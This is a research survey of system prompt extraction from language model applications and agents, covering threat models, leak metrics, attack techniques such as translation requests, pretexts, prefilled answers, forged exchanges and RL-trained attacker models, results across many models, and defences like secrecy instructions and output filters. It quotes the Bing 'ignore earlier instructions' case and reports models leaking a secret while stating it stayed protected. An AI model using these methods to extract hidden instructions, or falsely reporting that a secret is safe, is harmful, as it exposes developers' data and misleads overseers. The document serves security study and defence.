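# System prompt extraction from language model agents, and output fingerprinting as a defence

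## System prompts, extraction attacks and what counts as a leak

System prompt extraction, also called prompt leaking, means getting a language model to reveal instructions that a developer has placed in its input and keeps from the user. These instructions, known as the system prompt, come before the user's messages and define the model's role, including its name, its tone, the tasks it accepts and the requests it must refuse. An extraction attack is a query, or a series of queries, designed to make the model reveal them.

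Output fingerprinting is a defence in which a program stores short codes computed from the system prompt, compares everything the model writes with those codes, and blocks any answer that matches. How well this works depends heavily on what counts as a leak. In a verbatim leak, the model repeats all or part of its prompt word for word. In an altered leak, it paraphrases, translates or encodes the prompt in a way that still lets a reader recover it. A filter that looks for the prompt's exact wording will catch verbatim leaks but can easily miss altered ones, such as translations.

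### How an application builds the model's input

A chatbot on a company's website usually runs on a model that the company did not train, and the company contributes mostly the text around it. When a user types a question, the application's code assembles a list of messages, each with a role. The sample request in Cloudflare's *System prompt*, the documentation of a commercial search product, contains a "system" message with the developer's instruction and a "user" message with the question. The product adds document passages retrieved for the question, along with their metadata, and the model receives all of this together. If the developer has switched on query rewriting, an earlier model call rewords the question for the search engine under its own system prompt, so even a simple application may have two prompts to hide.

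An agent is a language model that can call tools (search, files, e-mail, code) and act over several steps. It needs even more text in its input, because the application has to describe each tool to the model. Mintlify's *What are system prompts*, a guide to extracted prompts, reproduces one of these descriptions from xAI's chatbot Grok. The description names the tool, "web_search", and explains what it does and which search operators it accepts. The system prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved documents and permissions together form the hidden context, which is everything in the model's input that the user does not see.

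Take an invented railway company whose booking assistant runs on this system prompt of 20 words:

> You are Ada, the booking assistant of Northwind Rail. Never offer refunds above 50 pounds without approval from a supervisor.

A customer asks for 80 pounds back on a cancelled train. Before the model runs, software flattens the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The 20-word system prompt comes first, then any tool descriptions, then the customer's question. At most, extra tokens mark where one role's text ends and the next begins. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that models such as GPT-3 simply received the prompt and query joined end to end, while GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat have special markers for the boundary. In either case, the model computes each next token from the whole sequence.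 That sequence must include the refund rule for the model to apply it, and nothing in the computation prevents the model from copying the rule out instead of following it.

Training teaches current models to give the system message priority over the user's, but this is a learned tendency that can fail. Boundary markers only help the model tell which text came from whom, and Zhang and colleagues extracted most prompts from models with these markers too. The attacker also gets the same target on every attempt, because the application puts the system prompt before each new query.

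### Why developers hide the prompt

The most obvious reason prompt extraction matters is commercial. If two companies rent the same model, much of the difference between their products lies in the system prompt, so a competitor who obtains the prompt can come close to reproducing the product. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare the system prompt to the core logic of a conventional program, and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. Some prompts are themselves products, sold on sites such as PromptBase.

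Other reasons depend on what developers write into their prompts. Yang and colleagues examined prompts leaked from 1,064 applications on six commercial platforms. Every leak revealed enough of the application's logic to clone its functions. In 5.1 per cent of cases the leak included workflow details, such as which tools the application calls and with what parameters; in 4.7 per cent it included material from private documents; and in 2.9 per cent it included the developer's personal details, such as a home address. Access secrets such as API keys (passwords that one program uses to identify itself to another) appeared in 1.6 per cent, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had pasted the key for a mapping service into the prompt. These small shares suggest that most developers mainly risk having their application copied, while a few also risk exposing a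 credential that a stranger could use the same day.

Rules are an intermediate case. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the list of risks kept by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states the daily transaction limit and the maximum loan. Someone who has read the limits knows what to try to get around. The same goes for a prompt that describes user roles, or the conditions under which the model should refuse. (OWASP's own advice is that no one should treat the prompt as a secret in the first place, a position with opponents.)

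Many developers try to protect a system prompt by adding an instruction not to repeat it, but that instruction is also part of the text it is supposed to protect. Cloudflare's sample prompt for answering questions from documents ends with such an instruction.

### Extraction, jailbreaking and prompt injection

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its maker has trained or instructed it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. That content comes from the model's general knowledge, whereas system prompt extraction targets text that is already in the model's input. This text is usually harmless in itself, such as a booking assistant's refund rule, so there is no particular reason to expect that training a model to refuse dangerous subjects will also make it refuse to reveal its system prompt.

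Prompt injection is harder to define, because people use the term in a wide and a narrow sense. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about it since 2022, describes it as an attack on applications built on top of language models. OWASP's definition covers any user prompt that alters the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This wide sense includes extraction, and Zhang and colleagues treat extraction as the special case in which the injected instruction is meant to make the model leak its prompt. In the narrow sense, often called indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in data that the model will process for the user, such as a web page, an e-mail or a shared file. This differs from extraction because the attacker wants the model to do something rather than reveal text.

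In practice, attackers combine these techniques. An attacker can plant an e-mail with instructions for an agent to send its system prompt to an outside address, which is extraction by indirect injection. Extraction can also help an attacker plan a jailbreak. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then writes an injection to get past those prohibitions. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 per cent of leaked prompts contained the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, which would be especially useful to such an attacker.

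### From the Sydney rules to public collections

System prompt extraction became widely known through a case involving Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft presented the chatbot as part of its new Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The next day, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, told it to ignore its earlier instructions and write out what was at the beginning of the document. It produced a list of rules. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023), the rules gave the chatbot the codename "Sydney", specified how it should introduce itself, and prohibited it from reproducing copyrighted lyrics or disclosing the name Sydney.

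The list could have been invented, since a language model can make up a plausible set of rules as readily as it can recite real ones. The next day another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as a developer at OpenAI, and on 14 February a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. By then Liu's original query had stopped working. He guessed that Microsoft had done little more than adjust a content filter, and he soon found another way to get the prompt. Later in 2023 Zhang and colleagues extracted the Bing prompt in Japanese and translated it back. The same request in English failed, and they thought this was probably because a filter was checking the output for the prompt's English wording. If so, Bing Chat was an early example of both output filtering and its typical weakness, which is that it can miss a prompt that has been translated.

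By May 2023, Rickard's *A List of Leaked System Prompts* had collected examples from Snap, Bing, ChatGPT, Perplexity and GitHub Copilot Chat. System prompts also grew longer. In 2025 Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist, extracted one from Anthropic's Claude that ran to 16,739 words, according to The AI Download's *Claude's System Prompt*.

Johnson's collection has since become the best-known of its kind, and a Washington Post report brought it to general readers in spring 2026. Kevin Schaul's "See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article" let readers edit a system prompt and watch the chatbot's answer change. *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) describes the report and comes from RC Trust, the German research centre where Anna Neumann, whom the Post interviewed, is a doctoral researcher. In.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek account of the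 same report, puts Johnson's extracted prompts at between 2,300 and 27,000 words per chatbot. Most of the rules concern the chatbot's personality or bring its answers into line with company policy, and some look odd out of context. OpenAI's programming tool Codex was instructed not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant, apparently because users had noticed the company's models starting to mention goblins excessively. Adding a line to the prompt is much quicker than training the model again, which is one reason these texts keep getting longer.

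The collection keeps pace with new releases. It covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about 70,000 GitHub users have bookmarked it, according to Context Awesome's index entry, *system_prompts_leaks*. Any given text in such a collection may not be reliable. *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model's Responses*, an analysis of one such leak by the French telecoms company Orange, cautions that the extraction method is not clearly documented. For some products, readers can compare the leaked prompt with an official text. Anthropic has published the prompts of its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). For many other products, readers have only the collector's word and the consistency of the results.

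### An attacker with a hundred queries

Anecdotes like Liu's do not tell a developer how likely a given prompt is to leak. For that, someone has to fix what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues did this with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal and powers, which is simple enough to write in two lines. A service holds a secret prompt p. A user sends a query q, and the service returns whatever the language model LM generates from the two together:

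f_p(q) = LM(p, q)

The attacker sends k attack queries a_1, …, a_k, collects the answers, and assembles from them a guess g at the prompt:

g = reconstruct(f_p(a_1), …, f_p(a_k))

Here "reconstruct" means any text manipulation the attacker chooses, such as picking the most credible answer, removing added symbols or translating everything back into English. So g does not have to appear in any single answer, and a defence that inspects answers one at a time may miss it.

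The attacker's powers are modest. Because services charge for queries and limit their rate, the number of queries, k, is about 100. The service resets after each query, so the attacker cannot build up an attack over a long conversation. The attacker sees only the generated text, not the probabilities the model assigned to each word, and knows nothing of the model's architecture or weights. In the experiments, the attack queries also came from a fixed list and were not adapted to earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues regard their high success rates as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Yang and colleagues, writing about commercial platforms three years later, allow the attacker unlimited queries through the public interface, which is closer to how a real product with a free tier works.

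The test prompts favour the attacker, though. Zhang and colleagues needed prompts whose true text they knew, so they used instructions from public datasets, role descriptions such as "act as a food critic", and the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, excluding conversations over 256 tokens. Measures that work well on a paragraph can give strange results on a prompt of 27,000 words.

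### Measuring a leak

Exact match by sentence is the strictest of the common measures. The guess g succeeds if every sentence of p appears in it, character for character. Zhang and colleagues check sentence by sentence because models tend to open with a phrase agreeing to the request or number the lines, which would make a comparison of the whole text fail. The measure still records a complete leak as a failure if the model changes a capital letter or doubles a space.

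So they added a more forgiving measure based on the longest common subsequence, or LCS: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. LCS recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the prompt:

LCS recall = |LCS(p, g)| / |p|

Zhang and colleagues count tokens, but words work as well for illustration. The literature often calls the measure ROUGE-L recall, after a method for scoring summaries. They count a guess as a leak if its recall is at least 90 per cent. The two measures can differ widely for the same attack. On a set of role descriptions, the attack extracted 14.4 per cent of Llama-2-chat-7B's prompts by exact match and 76.5 per cent by LCS recall.

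Suppose now that the railway's assistant outputs its prompt without the last three words, "from a supervisor". The common subsequence has 17 words, and 17/20 is 85 per cent. By the 90 per cent rule nothing has leaked, though the attacker knows the assistant's name, its employer, the refund limit and the fact that approval lifts it. Other outputs give results that are no less awkward:

| Output | Every sentence present? | LCS recall | Leak at 90%? |
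|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without its last three words | No | 17/20 = 85% | No |
| The refund sentence alone | No | 11/20 = 55% | No |
| Both sentences, in reverse order | Yes | 11/20 = 55% | No |
| Whole prompt, with "500" for "50" | No | 19/20 = 95% | Yes |
| A paraphrase | No | 5/20 = 25% | No |

The paraphrase in the last row is "This is Ada, who takes reservations for Northwind Rail. A supervisor must agree to any refund over 50 pounds." It reveals practically everything in the prompt but shares only five words with it in the same order. The output with "500" counts as a leak even though it misstates the refund threshold, the one fact worth knowing.

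Longer prompts make this worse. A guess at a 27,000-word prompt can miss 2,700 words and still count as a full leak, though the missing words might be the only ones that mattered. An attacker who extracts an unbroken run of 5,000 words scores under 19 per cent, which counts as a failure under the rule even if the run includes an API key.

The opposite error is a high score for an output that reveals nothing. Six of the railway prompt's 20 words are "you", "are", "the", "of", "from" and "a", so any long, innocent answer that contains these in that order scores at least 30 per cent. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) argues that, for long, structured prompts, stop words and repeated passages inflate scores that count single tokens, and that a high score need not mean the attacker has recovered the logic that matters. It proposes comparing whole sentences,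 and adds a measure that looks for structural keywords, including the system's identity, domain terms and behavioural constraints. For the railway these might be "Ada", "Northwind Rail", "refunds", "50 pounds" and "supervisor". The truncated output contains all of them except "supervisor". This measure seems to describe better what the attacker has gained, but someone has to decide which words are key.

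Another way to correct for padding is to measure how much of the output belongs to the prompt. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a test of the models inside agents, does this for attacks that must produce one exact text. It divides the length of the common subsequence by the length of the target text (recall) and by the length of the output (precision), then takes the smaller value. This correction is wrong for leaks, because an attacker can find the prompt inside a longer answer without help. If a 200-word answer contains the railway's full 20-word prompt, recall is 100 per cent and precision is 10 per cent, so the score would be 10 per cent even though the whole prompt leaked.

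Semantic similarity compares meaning, so it picks up the paraphrase that LCS recall missed. A separate model converts the prompt and the output each into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. But this measures relatedness, and an honest answer about Northwind's refunds is also related to the prompt. "Never" and "always" can also get similar vectors, because they appear in similar sentences. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that, with a defence called AdvGuard in place, an automated attack achieved substring matches in at most 2 per cent of cases on seven datasets, while semantic similarity ranged from 0.08 to 0.33. We can't tell from the score alone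 whether 0.33 reflects a partial leak or merely a reply on the same subject.

The remaining option is to use another language model as a judge. *PSM* (2025), which is about rewriting prompts so that they leak less, gives a judging model the original and the extracted text. The judge returns 1 if the extraction contains a paraphrase of the original and 0 if it does not fully preserve the meaning. An attack counts as successful if either this judge or LCS recall at 90 per cent finds a leak, so each can catch leaks the other misses. A judge can in principle distinguish 500 from 50, but it can also be wrong, and its verdict depends on how its instructions are worded. Because these instructions require the full meaning to be preserved, the judge would not count the refund sentence, leaked alone, as a leak, and LCS recall would miss it too.

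All of these measures require the true prompt for comparison, which an outside researcher testing a commercial product generally does not have. Where Yang and colleagues could reach the developers, they asked them to confirm suspected leaks. Otherwise they sent the same query ten times, kept a suspected leak only if at least seven of the ten answers had consistent content, and had two researchers review the logs separately. The reasoning is that a model would repeat the same content only if it were reciting its prompt. This test is reasonable but not proof, since a model could invent the same thing repeatedly. Even an official text may not settle the question. When Zhang and colleagues compared their extraction from Claude 3 Sonnet with the prompt that Anthropic had made public, three sentences were consistently missing and one was new. Extractions through several languages agreed with one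 another, so Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime.

Some information in a prompt can be disclosed without any of its text appearing in a reply, which leaves no text to measure. A customer can work out the refund limit by asking the railway's assistant for 45 pounds, then for 55, and comparing the replies, without seeing any of the prompt. OWASP considers it almost certain that attackers can learn many of a system's guardrails by using it and observing the results.

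## How extraction attacks work and how often they succeed

An attacker can infer a rule from an assistant's replies, as a customer could with the railway's refund limit, but this takes many questions and reveals one fact at a time. Most attackers instead try to extract the text of the system prompt. Their methods range from a one-line request to a second language model trained to write the requests, and in most published tests they succeed against more than 80 per cent of their targets. The main exceptions are several of the newest models from the largest developers, which have resisted a long series of attempts.

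### Requests to repeat, and requests in disguise

The simplest attack asks the model to repeat the text that came before the user's message. People often ask models to quote paragraphs or restate earlier answers, and the system prompt sits in the same sequence of tokens as everything else a model might quote. A model may also fail to separate the system prompt from the attack query. One GPT-4 extraction that Zhang and colleagues print ends with two sentences of the query.

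Many models that refuse this request will still perform a task on the prompt that requires writing out most of it, such as translating it, rewording it, numbering its lines or adapting it for customers in another country. Attackers also use translation and rewording to get past output filters, but these requests help even where there is no filter, apparently because the model treats them as ordinary tasks rather than demands for a secret. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) attacked 363 models and succeeded against 296. Requests of this kind were the first to succeed against 239 of those.

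### Pretexts and prepared answers

A pretext gives the model a reason to treat disclosure as permitted. Marvin von Hagen used one when he posed as an OpenAI developer to get Bing's rules. Other attackers claim to be running a compliance audit and make up a case number. The model cannot check such claims because it has only the text in its input.

In a subtler pretext, the attacker says that the user will never see a certain part of the answer, and asks the model to reason there about what is safe to disclose. When Serpa and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.5, the model wrote in the supposedly hidden part that the request was a trick to obtain the secret code, and quoted the code in the same sentence. The part meant to be visible was a harmless paragraph about information security.

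Another approach is to end the query with the first words of a compliant answer. A language model generates a likely continuation of its input, and once an answer has begun by agreeing to a request, the most likely continuation is to fulfil it. In a variant, the attacker forges a short exchange in which the assistant refuses, the user accepts the refusal, and the user then asks again in milder terms. Of the five queries that Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand, two ended with the start of an answer and one contained a forged exchange.

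These tricks seem to have become less effective. Late in their campaign, Serpa and colleagues tried various forms of text completion on eight models in 48 conversations, and fake system messages or an invented persona on 50 models in 99 conversations. No model revealed the code in any of these conversations.

In *RepeatLeakage*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined a request to repeat text with a prepared opening for the model's answer. Their template has three slots, which specify the part of the input to repeat, the output format, and the beginning of a compliant answer. They credit much of the template's success to the first slot. Earlier queries had asked for the "conversation", which models do not always interpret as including the system prompt.

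Peng and colleagues tested the template on three small open models, using 90 system prompts leaked from applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. A single query recovered the prompt almost exactly, as measured by a semantic similarity score, in 68.9 per cent of cases on Llama-3, 72.2 per cent on Qwen2 and 77.8 per cent on Phi-3. The queries of Zhang and colleagues, which had worked very well in their own tests, failed in 51 to 93 per cent of cases here. Much of the difference is probably because Peng and colleagues scored single attempts, while Zhang and colleagues sent up to 105 queries for each prompt and kept the most credible answer.

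### Queries written by a program

Writing queries by hand is slow, and some researchers have automated it. PLeak, an attack that Hui and colleagues published in 2024, optimises the query. *PrivAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes PLeak as building on a jailbreaking technique that uses the model's gradients. The attacker starts with a model whose system prompt is known and calculates the probability that the model will output that prompt in response to the query. The gradients indicate which changes to the query's tokens should raise that probability. The program makes one of these changes and recalculates, repeating the process until the model outputs the prompt.

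The method needs access to the model's internals, which a customer of a commercial chatbot does not have. An attacker without this access would have to optimise the query on an open model and hope that it also works on the real target. Another automated attack, PromptFuzz, needs only the target's answers. It starts with a set of existing queries, has a language model rewrite them at random, and keeps the versions that work best. Nie and colleagues found it less effective than their own method because its results depend so much on luck and on the initial queries.

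Their method, PrivAgent, uses reinforcement learning to train an open language model as the attacker. The attacker writes a query, the target answers, and a program gives a higher reward the more closely the answer matches the true prompt. Training makes the attacker more likely to write queries that earn high rewards. An answer that reveals only the railway's refund sentence should still earn something, so that the next query can build on it. If only a complete extraction counted, almost every early attempt would score zero and the training would amount to random search. Nie and colleagues also adjust how randomly the attacker writes according to how well it is doing, and encourage it to produce varied queries.

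Training PrivAgent requires prompts that the attacker already knows, but it can then be used on models and prompts it was not trained on. It outperformed earlier automated attacks on six widely used models, and Nie and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent on applications in the GPT Store.

*PRSA* (2025) uses example inputs and outputs to infer a prompt with the same function as the original. Serpa and colleagues report that it cloned 46 per cent of a sample of prompts sold on PromptBase, using only the one example shown in each listing. Output fingerprinting cannot stop this attack, because the application never outputs any part of its prompt.

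### Attacks over several turns

In Zhang and colleagues' threat model, each of the attacker's queries starts a new conversation. In a real chat, earlier messages remain in the input, so the attacker can react to a refusal or use one answer to prepare the next request.

In one attack used by Serpa and colleagues, the attacker presents the chat as a document and asks the model to fill in a form with details from it, including any 16-character code. In a printed example, the model left the code field blank but copied out the system prompt's prohibitions, including the one against revealing the code. The attacker then complained that the form was incomplete, and the model filled in the code. For 21 models, this two-message attack was the first to succeed. In another conversation, the attacker obtained a series of small agreements before asking for the code, and this worked on one model in five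 messages. Most of the campaign's attempts were a single message, so these counts provide little evidence of how well longer conversations could work.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

An attacker who extracts a plausible prompt still does not know whether it is genuine. The usual test is whether separate extractions agree. To quantify this, Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contains by comparing it with other extractions of the same prompt. They used 16,000 training examples made from extractions of prompts they already knew.

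The estimate could depend on the order in which DeBERTa reads the other extractions, so they shuffle the order eight times and average the results. If e_i is the extraction under test, f the trained model's estimate, and π a random ordering of the remaining extractions, the confidence is

P(e_i) = E_π[ f(e_i | π(e_{j≠i})) ]

where E_π is the average over orderings. The attacker submits the extraction with the highest P as the final guess, and P also indicates how far to trust it.

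For five of the six models in the main comparison, more than 90 per cent of the guesses with a confidence of at least 90 per cent were real leaks, on all three sets of prompts. But the attack succeeded so often that, on several models, an attacker who believed every guess would also have been right more than 90 per cent of the time. The sixth model, Alpaca-7B, is a harder test of the confidence estimator because only 68 per cent of its guesses were leaks on average. The estimator helped noticeably there, but only about 80 per cent of the confident guesses were real leaks.

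Extractions can also agree only in part. Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt of Google's Bard in four languages and considered the results consistent. In translation, all four begin with much the same description of Bard, but the German and Dutch versions then list different abilities from the Spanish and French ones. The four extractions from ChatGPT are more convincing because they all give the current date as 1 November 2023. A model cannot have learned the current date in training, so the date must have come from the input.

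Behaviour can provide further evidence. According to Serpa and colleagues, a prompt that *PRSA* obtained from a popular mathematics application described an Easter egg, and the developer confirmed that the Easter egg existed. Zhang and colleagues also used behaviour to identify the model behind a service. They gave their extracted prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They identified the correct model for 71.7 per cent of 60 test services, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

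Peng and colleagues claim that repetition is itself a kind of guarantee that text came from the input, because a model that repeats text draws on its input and not on knowledge stored in its parameters. They had models either complete a fact, such as the capital of France, or repeat the sentence that contained it, and then added noise to the model's representation of one noun. On one dataset, the probability that Llama-3 gave to the right answer fell from 0.92 to 0.40 for facts, but only from 0.75 to 0.69 for repetition. However, they judged repetition only by its first token and added noise only to later tokens, so they never added noise to the word that the model had to copy. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a private prompt is unlikely to be in the training data, but it applies only if the model is really repeating text, which an attacker cannot be sure of.

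### Eleven models in 2023

Researchers still compare their results with the first systematic measurements, though these are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues started with their five handwritten queries, which already extracted most of the prompts they used for development. They then had GPT-4 write 100 paraphrases, making 105 queries in total. They tried these on 500 machine-written instructions, 200 opening messages from ChatGPT conversations and 153 role descriptions. They tested GPT-4 with only the 15 queries that had worked best in development, because it was expensive to run on so many prompts. Attacking a single prompt cost less than a dollar.

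None of the test prompts included an instruction to keep the prompt secret, and no filter checked the output. The figures below are averages over the three sets of prompts.

| Model | Every sentence exact | LCS recall of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 7B | 68.0% | 94.5% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 13B | 74.1% | 93.3% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 53.8% | 83.5% |
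| Vicuna 1.5, 13B | 42.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2-chat, 7B | 44.6% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2-chat, 13B | 51.5% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2-chat, 70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

Sampling the models' output more randomly made little difference to leakage in most cases. Longer prompts leaked very slightly less (correlation −0.07), but all the test prompts were far shorter than those in today's products.

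Zhang and colleagues also asked whether more capable models leak more, since they follow instructions better, including an attacker's. Across the eleven models, the extraction rate correlated only weakly (0.28) with the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and with so few models this could easily be chance. Within the Llama-2-chat family, larger models did leak more. GPT-4 leaked a little less than GPT-3.5, but it received a seventh as many queries.

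### 1,200 applications on sale

Tests on laboratory prompts don't show how well real products resist extraction. Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent-building services of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category, and took their attack queries from public collections by security enthusiasts.

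Yang and colleagues counted a leak only if a developer confirmed it, or if it passed the seven-in-ten consistency check and manual review described earlier. By that count, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 81 to 93.5 per cent across platforms. They do not say which platform had which rate, so readers cannot tell whether agents with tools leak more than plain chatbots.

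The seven-in-ten rule can also exclude real leaks. An application that discloses its prompt on half of all attempts would meet the rule for a given query only about 17 per cent of the time, yet an attacker who tried ten times would almost certainly get the prompt. The true share of vulnerable applications may therefore be higher than 88.7 per cent.

About 52 per cent of the leaking applications, or roughly 550, had an instruction in their prompts against disclosure. Even if all 136 applications that did not leak also had such an instruction, about 80 per cent of the applications with one would still have leaked.

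### 363 models and a planted code

Serpa and colleagues avoided the verification problem by planting the secret themselves. In their study, Nevan, every model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and told the model never to reveal it, whether in prose, translation, a riddle or a game. They counted any answer containing the code as a leak.

Serpa and colleagues took their models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models through one interface. After removing duplicates, they fixed the list at 363 models on 6 October 2026. The attacker was OpenCode, a programming agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which a human researcher steered through a chat. The agent could reach the models only through a program that recorded every exchange and blanked out the code before passing on the answer. It could therefore tell whether it had succeeded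 but never saw the code, so it could not cheat by carrying the code from one model to the next.

The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82 per cent, and failed with 50. Another 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio, and excluding them raises the share to 86 per cent. The agent also succeeded with four models released after the list was fixed.

A model left the queue as soon as it gave up the code, so each success belongs to whichever technique got there first:

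| What the successful request did | Models |
|---|---|
| Had the prompt translated, localised or reworded in another language | 166 |
| Had the prompt reworded or reformatted in English | 73 |
| Had the model fill in a form from the chat | 21 |
| Had the model deliberate in a separate part of the answer | 19 |
| Had the model play both attacker and target | 8 |
| Claimed an audit | 5 |
| Had the model save its instructions to a file | 3 |
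| Built up small agreements | 1 |

These counts can't be used to rank the techniques, because the techniques weren't tried on the same models. Translation into French came first and succeeded against 116 models, many of which might have been just as vulnerable to another technique. Later techniques were tried only on models that had already resisted several attacks. The agent worked unsupervised for about five and a half hours and succeeded against 59 of these resistant models. The researcher then resumed steering, and some 2,700 further conversations produced only one more success.

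Serpa and colleagues describe their test as an exact match, but the form-filling attack asked for the code in capitals, and the example answer they print is in capitals. The check must therefore have ignored case, at least for that attack. The code contains 14 letters, so an attacker who has it only in capitals is left with 16,384 possible versions. A case-sensitive count could remove up to 21 models from the total, unless a later technique would also have worked on them.

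Some models leaked the code while refusing to reveal it. The agent sent MiniMax M2.7 a long, fabricated audit manual that required the model to copy out its instructions. The model correctly called this a prompt injection, but quoted the code while explaining that the manual was designed to make the model reproduce it. It then stated that the code remained protected. An older model, MiniMax M1, replied that it could not repeat its system message because the message contained a secret code, and included the code in that reply. Both models identified what they had to protect but leaked it by describing it too precisely.

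A refusal can reveal information about a secret without quoting it. Serpa and colleagues asked three models to repeat lists of random three-character strings. When a list included the first three characters of the secret code, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-pro refused in 8 of 20 attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 10 of 20. Neither refused any of the 20 lists without the fragment. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated every list. An attacker could in principle use such refusals to test guesses and assemble a code piece by piece, though Serpa and colleagues did not go that far.

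### Where the results disagree

The 50 models that did not reveal the code include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Older models from the same developers, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5, revealed it. In this test, the most capable models were among the hardest to attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction in 2023. Newer models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5 did not reveal the code but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did. Serpa and colleagues stress that if a model did not reveal the code, that shows only that their own attempts failed.

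Nevan's results also conflict with the public collections of leaked prompts. Johnson's collection includes prompts for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all models that protected the code in Nevan. Some of the collected texts may be inaccurate, but the conflict probably also arises because the prompts differ. Nevan's system prompt contains little except a secret and an order to guard it, while a commercial prompt may run to thousands of words about tone, tools and formatting, most of which nobody has told the model to hide. So a model could be very good at guarding one marked string and still recite the rest of its instructions.

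Estimates for the GPT Store vary even more. Nie and colleagues report 100 per cent. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues that found 92.2 per cent of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable. They also cite *PRSA*, which obtained the prompts of 52 out of 100 popular applications. Those applications had protections against leaking, which may explain much of the gap. A developer would learn more about how exposed a particular prompt is by attacking it than by relying on one of these percentages.

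## Defences inside the prompt and the model

The most common defence against extraction is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the prompt. About 52 per cent of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues examined had such an instruction, so it doesn't prevent every leak. Published measurements disagree on how much it helps. In one study, secrecy instructions cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4 from as high as 99 per cent to zero, but in another, models with such an instruction still revealed much of their prompts.

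### Secrecy instructions against three attacks

Das, Amini and Wu (2025) report the encouraging result in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2). They took the system prompts from three public collections. One held 1,250 short synthetic multilingual prompts, and another held 254 short role descriptions for ChatGPT. The third held longer prompts resembling those of real applications, and they used the first 200.

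They wrote three attacks that asked for the exact prompt with nothing added. One led the model through the task step by step, one gave examples of good and bad answers, and one placed the request between two harmless questions. An attack succeeded if the cosine similarity between the output and the true prompt was at least 0.9.

Das and colleagues then tried three defences. The instruction defence appends safety instructions to the system prompt, and the sandwich defence puts them before and after the prompt. The output filter replaces an answer with a refusal if the answer contains the whole prompt or a run of the prompt's words longer than a set threshold. The ranges below cover all attacks and collections.

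| Model | No defence | Instruction | Sandwich | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
| Falcon-3 | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 1–7% |
| Gemma-2 | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

The instruction defence stopped every attack on the two OpenAI models and most attacks on Llama-3. It did little for Gemma-2, or for Falcon-3 on the ChatGPT role descriptions, where attacks still succeeded 79 per cent of the time. Adding instructions on both sides protected Falcon-3 but not Gemma-2. The study cites TxGemma, a version of Gemma for research on medical therapies, whose specialised training may have made it worse at following general instructions.

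For each model and collection, all three attacks have exactly the same success rate under the instruction defence, although their rates differed by up to 41 percentage points without it. This suggests that each shared figure comes from a single measurement, so the table may contain less evidence for the defence than it appears to.

The filter was the only defence that worked reasonably well on Gemma-2. Its worst result was 32 per cent, for one attack on Llama-3 with the role descriptions. These descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so a slightly altered copy may contain no run of words long enough to trigger the filter. But the attacks all asked for an exact copy, which this kind of filter catches best.

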